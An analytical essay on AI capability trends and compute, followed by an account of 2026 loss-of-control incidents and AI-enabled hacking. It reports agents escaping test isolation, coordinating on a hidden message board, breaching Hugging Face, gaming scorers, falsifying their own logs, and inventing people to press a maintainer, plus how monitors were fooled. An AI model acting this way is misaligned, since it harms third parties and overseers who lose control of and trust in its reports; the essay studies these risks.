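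This gives a rough way to estimate the effect of slower compute growth. Under a power law, equal multiples of compute bring equal proportional improvements, so the speed of progress depends on the logarithm of the yearly multiple. The third row of the table assumes that discoveries slow in proportion to compute, and the last two assume that algorithmic progress doubles its pace, from threefold to ninefold a year.

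| Growth in training compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Speed of progress (recent trend = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 1.00 |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 0.74 |
| 2.5× | 1.9× | 4.7× | 0.57 |
| 2.5× | 9× | 22.5× | 1.15 |
| 5× | 9× | 45× | 1.41 |

If compute grew only as fast as chip production, progress would slow by between a quarter and two fifths, unless something else sped up. That would matter, but a dangerous model that would have taken three years would still arrive in four or five.

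Methods might not keep improving without more compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and some methods may only work at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks algorithmic progress could be much slower if developers couldn't keep making their training runs larger. He also argues that recent progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this worry, held by some economists, which is that extra research labour makes little difference when compute for experiments is short. A shortage could still have that effect later.

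A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a different reason to expect progress to slow. Reinforcement learning once used a tiny part of developers' compute, so they could increase it much faster than their total. If it began at 1% of training compute and grew tenfold a year, it would equal the original total in two years, and after that it could grow no faster than total compute. In one of the post's scenarios, this slows progress to its earlier pace by the end of 2026. The slowdown hasn't yet appeared on the broadest index of capability, where the latest record was above the trend.

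### Measuring capability directly

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into one score for each model, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, which lets it compare models that didn't all take the same tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

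The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, each tenfold increase added about five points at that older rate.

The jump from 6 points to 14 is hard to attribute to faster growth in training compute, because Epoch describes that growth as a steady fivefold a year. Reasoning seems to have increased the capability gained from each unit of compute and given developers a new way to use it. However, Epoch has had little information about the training of the leading closed models since early 2025, so it may have missed a faster rise in their compute.

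Progress since March 2026 looks faster still. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 that month and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a gain of about 23 points a year. A rate calculated from two models is unreliable, though, and Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, which can move older scores by a few points.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. METR times paid, skilled people as they attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model as an agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time.

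A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually work several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, so an agent may do much better or worse on a particular one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

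METR's original data showed the time horizon doubling every seven months. More recent data show it doubling about every four months, or growing roughly sevenfold to eightfold a year. But the measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, and METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) expanded its tests in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Even after this expansion, the upper bound for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate.

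In November METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

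This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can often tell immediately whether an attack has worked.

### Why progress sped up

METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its earlier pace is the most important evidence that something besides the buildout is now driving progress. The estimate starts from an internal version of the ECI, on which Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

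That finding is about the change in speed, and compute can still account for much of the progress itself. If the pace of overall progress doubled while training compute kept growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 225-fold a year instead of 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute would directly account for about 30% of that progress, down from about 60%.

METR guesses that AI assistance caused most of the speed-up. If so, Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimates that the assistance is equivalent to about ten times as much research labour. She assumes that only progress in methods accelerated, in which case methods would have to improve about 2.5–3 times as fast as before to double overall progress. She uses a range of 2–3 to allow for uncertainty. She also assumes that discoveries depend equally on research labour and on compute for experiments, so that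 their rate is proportional to the square root of labour × compute. With the same compute, doubling or tripling the rate of discovery then takes four to nine times as much labour. She settles on about tenfold because new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for 30% of discovery and compute for 70%, making discovery 2.5 times faster would take about 21 times the labour. Self-reports are also weak evidence. In July, METR (2026) listed speed-up estimates of about fourfold from Anthropic and twofold from METR's own research, and noted that both sources urged great caution.

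Anthropic rated how much of the work Claude did in 378 kinds of research and engineering task. According to Globaia, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, and had fully automated none of it. But the acceleration began before then, around October 2025. AI can speed people up without leading the work, but it is unlikely to have caused most of the early acceleration. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

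Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread dating from 2024, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning. Anthropic's models had no such speedup until late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, for the same reason, at different times. The frontier isn't now moving at four times its old pace, as it should be if AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first.

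This explanation gets further support from a drop in METR's speed-up estimate, from 1.9 to 1.4, when it added other companies' models to its calculation. METR says the lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was catching up in 2025, or may be too low if its rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to maintain that there was only a single jump, when it introduced Mythos, although its public models alone could suggest this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic sped up, but much less confident that AI assistance is the main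 reason or that the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

OpenAI's loss figures show an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Steady growth in compute can't explain the acceleration, because under the scaling law it would make loss fall more and more slowly.

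A sudden increase in compute could explain part of the faster fall in loss. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. It also had a backlog of unused compute for a series of larger runs. If so, much of the change comes from catching up, and compute is one of the main causes. The loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

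Some of the change might also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the graph doesn't correct for changes in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the curve's shape, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement problems explain the whole change. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a similar break. METR's tentative explanation, from a research note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work. A model that predicts text better but gains less from long reasoning could have a much lower loss without a correspondingly higher capability score.

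Google DeepMind's evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the lab's October report, which found no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and more investment in its organisation. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, now the lab's chief, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

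AI assistance might have become much more useful in those few weeks, or it might have contributed a lot without making overall progress faster than before. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu's remarks came from an interview. The report also shows that a large speed-up at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean a similar one across the industry.

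Even if AI assistance is now the main cause, the buildout still matters, because AI systems that do research run on chips. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. With more chips, the company could run more agents and test more of their ideas. The effect of a new data centre may therefore appear in the statistics as better methods.

### Separating compute from other causes

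The simplest useful disclosure would be the graph Raschka has asked for, a version of OpenAI's that plots loss against training compute instead of time. Compute would explain the change if the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, while better methods would explain it if they lay well below that curve.

A developer could get a clearer answer by training four models, one for each combination of old or new methods and a small or large amount of compute. Suppose, on the invented scale used earlier, that the old methods reach a loss of 2.00 with the small amount and 1.71 with ten times as much, while the new methods reach 1.80 with the small amount. The new methods are then worth about 4.4 times the compute, and compute accounts for about 60% of the combined improvement. The fourth model, with new methods and ten times the compute, should reach 1.57. A loss below 1.57 would mean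 that some of the new methods depend on scale, so slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

Measuring how much AI assistance contributes would require a different experiment, comparing similar research teams that work with and without it. METR considers this very difficult to do accurately, and few companies would willingly withhold AI from their own researchers. Publishing the evidence that Anthropic redacted would help, but the company says doing so could speed up other developers.

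Epoch expects compute growth to slow after 2027, which may show how much AI progress depends on compute. If the ECI still rises by 14 points a year or more after that slowdown, compute was contributing less than advocates of a compute cap assume. A clear slowdown in the ECI's rise would suggest that limits on compute could slow AI substantially. Hyperion and several other giant sites will probably have been running for a year or more by the time this result is available.

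## What the incidents and audits of 2026 show about loss of control

The best evidence on whether developers could lose control of their AI systems comes from a spring 2026 audit of four leading companies and from the incidents developers disclosed from July onwards.

### METR's audit of four companies

METR looked for signs that AI agents could start a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For a month from 16 February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

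METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that a computer could easily check their progress. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all skills a rogue deployment would need to last.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

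To test how much opportunity a misbehaving model would have, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but could plan in private. Today's models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and monitors can read it. If the monitors could also have read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately.

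METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. A company that was actively investigating would have found a large deployment, and a company that made shutting it down a high priority would have succeeded. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The first of those reassurances applies only once the company suspects something and investigates. An agent that is bad at hiding from an investigation may still do a lot of damage before then.

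The audit also had limits, and METR is unusually frank about them. Any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it. Companies could remove confidential details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions. Because METR needs good relations with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies could not veto the final report, however. The report is therefore useful evidence about the four companies as a group, but a poor guide to which of them is safest.

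### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI gave its account of the July break-in at Hugging Face in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. It also gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published their findings on the same day, 26 August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

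The trouble began two months before the attack, during training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get out through an internal server that supplied OpenAI's agents with software. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent left a note on the same server asking other agents for a different file that it was missing. More agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had a message board. By 26 May some of them had used information from the board to reach the internet.

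According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff came across this activity three times before the attack.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not grasp how significant the board was |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking evaluation using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
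| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the server, and their heavy traffic had crashed it | Staff repaired and rebuilt the server, which erased the board, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |

The response of 5 July was inadequate because it repaired one fault without changing the agents' habit of looking for faults. The main model behind the later attack was also in training while the first board existed, so it may have learned during training that such boards were useful.

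When evaluations resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to reach the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with one another.

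Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave a request for help on the rebuilt server. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the test's published description, and in their written reasoning they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check. OpenAI's scorer did not make it, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

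An agent with an unusually large budget became the main organiser. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. On 10 July another agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day agents used these and flaws they had discovered in Hugging Face's software to start running their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of those active on the board at the time. They reached dozens of servers, gained administrator access to parts of the system and copied private data.

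Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster there. A security alert that day led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the next day staff connected them to the Hugging Face breach.

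OpenAI stopped the evaluation soon after investigating the alert and had shut down nearly all work with that family of models by 23 July, although it found one more version still running on 29 July. OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what was happening, but this took eight days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, since OpenAI had launched them and knew they were running, though it did not know what they were doing.

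Better monitoring coverage would probably have closed that gap. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on this evaluation. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, they flagged the activity early enough to have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the attacking agents already had a way to get the answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. This corrected part of the earlier account. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

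This is still reward hacking, but an elaborate form of it. Agents near the end of their budgets agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in doing this, and about 7% succeeded in places, in what appeared to be small tests. In the written reasoning the investigators saw on this subject, the agents always aimed to fool the automated scorer, never people. But human investigators use the same records, and the data these three investigators received included some of the falsified entries.

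Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and some refused to take part. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as permission. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as an unintended extension of training that taught agents to work together. If so, their ability to work together became dangerous because they had not learned whose instructions to accept.

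The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The questions they agreed with OpenAI in advance did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. They estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

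They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model they used for the search made errors that they took some time to notice, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their realising. The broad sequence of events is well supported, because OpenAI's account agrees with theirs. Their judgments about motives are less certain, and they discovered the falsified records only on their second-to-last day.

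### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI's announcement in July led other companies to check their own records. Anthropic (2026) found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. In each case the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an outside testing partner had left the connection open by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

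Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. But when its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

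This finding also weakens one of the reassurances in METR's audit, which relied on people and monitors being able to read a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. Another new Anthropic system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

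Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company. Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question the company's safeguards and how it had authorised weaker ones for the test. Osmonbekov (2026) counted Meta as the third leading developer to report such an incident, after Anthropic and OpenAI. Google later confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to the report quoted by Willison (2026), the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the system belonged to a real company.

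Several developers had similar accidents partly because they used the same contractor, Irregular. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) identifies Irregular as the testing company in Meta's case. Irregular also ran Google's test and was involved in the incidents at Anthropic and a separate one that OpenAI disclosed. The contractor's mistakes explain how the models reached the internet, but not why they behaved differently once online. Gemini stopped, while Mythos 5 continued despite a great deal of evidence that its targets were real.

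The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access for a hacking exercise in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts at the exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of raising the alarm and found no resulting harm, though it thinks that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

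In its four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. But AISI saw the same model, Mythos 5, edit its earlier posts to make them look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code, and leave messages offering to work with other agents on the exercise. A model's conduct in a few incidents is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in a slightly different setting.

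OpenAI had another incident in September, after it had tightened its isolation. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September. The incident is better evidence of how hard isolation is than of what the model would have done with more access. It also weakens the case that the July attack was just the result of one careless set-up.

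### Halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compared the attack with the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or opened an answer file. Measured against those, she wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that agents will be capable of a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

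She did not predict a takeover by that date. In her scenario, the hidden agents first compromise the systems meant to detect them, then recruit newer, more capable models as the company trains them. The company keeps handing over more work until the agents control its operations and the development of future AI. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same AI systems.

Some of the July evidence supports her. The agents kept projects going longer than any single agent ran. The agent that started the board, for example, handed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. On 19 July, copies of a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. A rogue deployment would need to do much the same to outlast the agents that started it.

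The figure of 50% is harder to defend. It rests on a comparison between the attack and earlier reward hacks, but nobody knows how difficult the remaining steps are, and they may be much harder than those already taken. The agents were careless about human observers, crashed the server they depended on and left more than a million entries on it for investigators to find. They would have had to deceive people who were looking for them, and METR had found that they did this badly. Cotra replies that they were not trying to deceive people and could easily have done so if they had tried. That is possible, but the incident is not evidence for it.

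Other readers gave simpler explanations. One asked why OpenAI had not tested the agents on machines with no connection to the internet or to one another. Anthropic similarly believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. OpenAI also ran the July test without the protections its customers get. It later found that its standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. These are good reasons to doubt that the public versions of these models would often behave this way.

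Good isolation would have prevented most of these incidents, but it is difficult to maintain. The agents needed software to do their work, and they got out through the server that supplied it. Commercial agents need email, files and the web, so their developers can't isolate them completely.

Another reader of Cotra's post thought "rogue agency" was the wrong description, because communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may all help an agent that is trying very hard to complete a task. The evidence mostly fits this explanation. Agents helped others at the expense of their own scores, but their shared aim was still to pass a test. Nobody has reported an agent that sought computing power or secrecy for a purpose beyond the exercise it was given.

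That matters for loss of control because an agent that only wants to pass a test has no reason to continue once the test is over, so its operators can change the test or end it. An agent with a lasting goal would have a reason to resist them. The 2026 incidents are strong evidence of agents that only want to pass a test, but almost no evidence of agents with lasting goals. Cotra's forecast would be much more plausible if investigators found agents hiding from people rather than from a scorer, or securing chips to run on after their assigned work had ended. METR tentatively plans another audit for late 2026, which could look for both.

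### What compute contributed

Size did not set the main model apart, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The main model made up about 95% of the agents in the attack, though this is not a fair comparison of the two because it also depends on how many copies of each OpenAI launched. But OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits were central to what happened.

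That training also used compute, and some of that compute made the model worse because OpenAI was rewarding the wrong behaviour. During a run that contributed to the model, the training process rewarded agents for searching their surroundings for hidden files and evaluation code, and they did so more and more often. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. Anthropic found no comparable increase in biased reasoning during its own training runs, so longer training does not always have this effect.

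The compute used to run the agents contributed more directly to the attack. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. It also found that agents tended to try riskier strategies the longer they worked on a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its part in the attack, warned that persistence gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted.

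The number of agents matters for the same reason. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment in each hour of work. One agent running for three days would have a 0.7% chance of finding one. If a thousand agents ran for three days and their chances were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

The message board then made one agent's discovery available to all the others. OpenAI says the board let agents pool work and computing power from tests that should have been separate. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. The number of agents would have mattered much less if each had needed to find its own way out.

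### How many agents a large site could run

A rough calculation shows how many agents a large data centre could support. The inputs are assumptions because developers do not publish these figures for their frontier models.

1. Suppose a model uses 200 billion of its parameters for each token it produces, at a cost of 2 FLOP per parameter. Each token then takes 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
2. An agent producing 50 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.
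3. An H100-equivalent has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Suppose it achieves 10% of this, because chips running a model spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. That leaves 10¹⁴.
4. Dividing 10¹⁴ by 2 × 10¹³ gives five agents per H100-equivalent, or 7.5 million at a site with 1.5 million of them, about the size of Colossus 2.

The table changes these assumptions.

| Change | Agents per H100-equivalent | Agents at the site |
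|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7.5 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 1 | 1.5 million |
| 2% of peak speed | 1 | 1.5 million |
| Both of the above | 0.2 | 300,000 |
| 500 tokens a second per agent | 0.5 | 750,000 |
| Agents spend half their time waiting for other software | 10 | 15 million |

The answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Long tasks probably lower it, because a model needs more memory and computation as the text it must track grows. Even the lowest figure in the table is ten times the roughly 30,000 agents working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August.

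By the same arithmetic, the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board needed about 240 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.02% of Colossus 2. If all of them had run for four days, they would have used about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/60,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. So once the model exists, an attack like this doesn't require a giant data centre. The 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty would leave in private hands could run about 80 such agents. A limit on data centre size could have prevented the attack only by preventing the model's training.

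A group of 7.5 million agents would not be 6,000 times as dangerous as a group of 1,200. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so if one is bad at strategy or concealment, a million probably are too. Extra attempts help most with tasks such as hacking, where success is obvious. Agents in large groups also interfere with one another, as in July, when some blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. Large groups are easier to notice too, which is how OpenAI discovered the compromised server on 5 July.

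The buildout's larger sites could make a small rogue deployment easier to hide, unless the company knows what every job on its chips is for. A thousand rogue agents would need about 200 H100-equivalents. That is 2% of a cluster of 10,000 and might show up in the accounts, but it is about 0.01% of a site with 1.5 million.

Companies can also use the extra chips to monitor their agents. OpenAI is devoting much more compute to monitors that read models' reasoning. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Thorough review is expensive. The three investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of free computing to study 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. At that price, reviewing one transcript from each of 7.5 million agents would cost more than $2 billion, so companies will have to rely on much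 cheaper automated checks for nearly all of them.

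## Whether misuse depends on frontier-scale compute

Criminals with a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack could rent enough chips for a similar attack. But only a developer with a great deal of compute could have trained that model in the first place. Misuse therefore depends on frontier-scale compute when a developer first creates a dangerous ability, and much less afterwards.

### How an ability reaches people with few chips

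The simplest way for a criminal to misuse a frontier model is to pay for an account and trick the model into helping. A criminal could also steal the model itself. A trillion parameters (or "weights") at one byte each fit on a portable drive, so OpenAI has added encryption and other protections for the weights of its more capable models. A rival developer can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed to reproduce a given ability.

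Once one developer has reproduced an ability in an open-weight model, anyone can download the model's parameters instead of training their own. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 320 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them could hold the model and have half its memory free for running it. MIRI's treaty would let private owners keep 16 H100s.

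An attack can also be very cheap to run. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the code for Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $1,000 buys less computing than Colossus 2 does in one second.

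### Hacking

Spies and criminals already use AI. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which its model Claude did most of the hacking. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first large campaign of its kind. It adds that suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. The evidence for the August attack is weaker than for the 2025 campaign, because Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and its account of the attack is second-hand.

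The spies of 2025 used Anthropic's data centre instead of needing their own, which let Anthropic see what they were doing and stop them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about a good-enough model that criminals run privately. He argues that most criminal groups don't depend on any single difficult task, but that a private team of agents could help them at every stage of a break-in.

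The best closed models can do much more. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. AISI tests this kind of ability on simulated company networks, including one where the attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed this attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed the attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten. The simulated networks have no staff trying to remove intruders, so the model would probably do worse against a well-defended company.

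On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. A model is Critical, in OpenAI's terms, if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
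- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra is the first of the company's models to meet the threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

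There is much less evidence of new damage. In mid-September, the security practitioner Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers were using AI to improve fraudulent emails, clone websites and carry out parts of some attacks, but that he had seen no rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws. His best guess was that criminals do well enough by exploiting old, unpatched flaws. If so, they may not use the most advanced AI abilities until defenders have closed the easier ways in.

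Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. Three weeks later, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by this view but admits to being nervous about it. He describes a run of critical flaws in widely used software that people were calling "Black October", and a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Defenders find many of the flaws that get disclosed, so a surge in disclosures is poor evidence of a surge in attacks, though it does show how many flaws there were for attackers to find.

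### Biology

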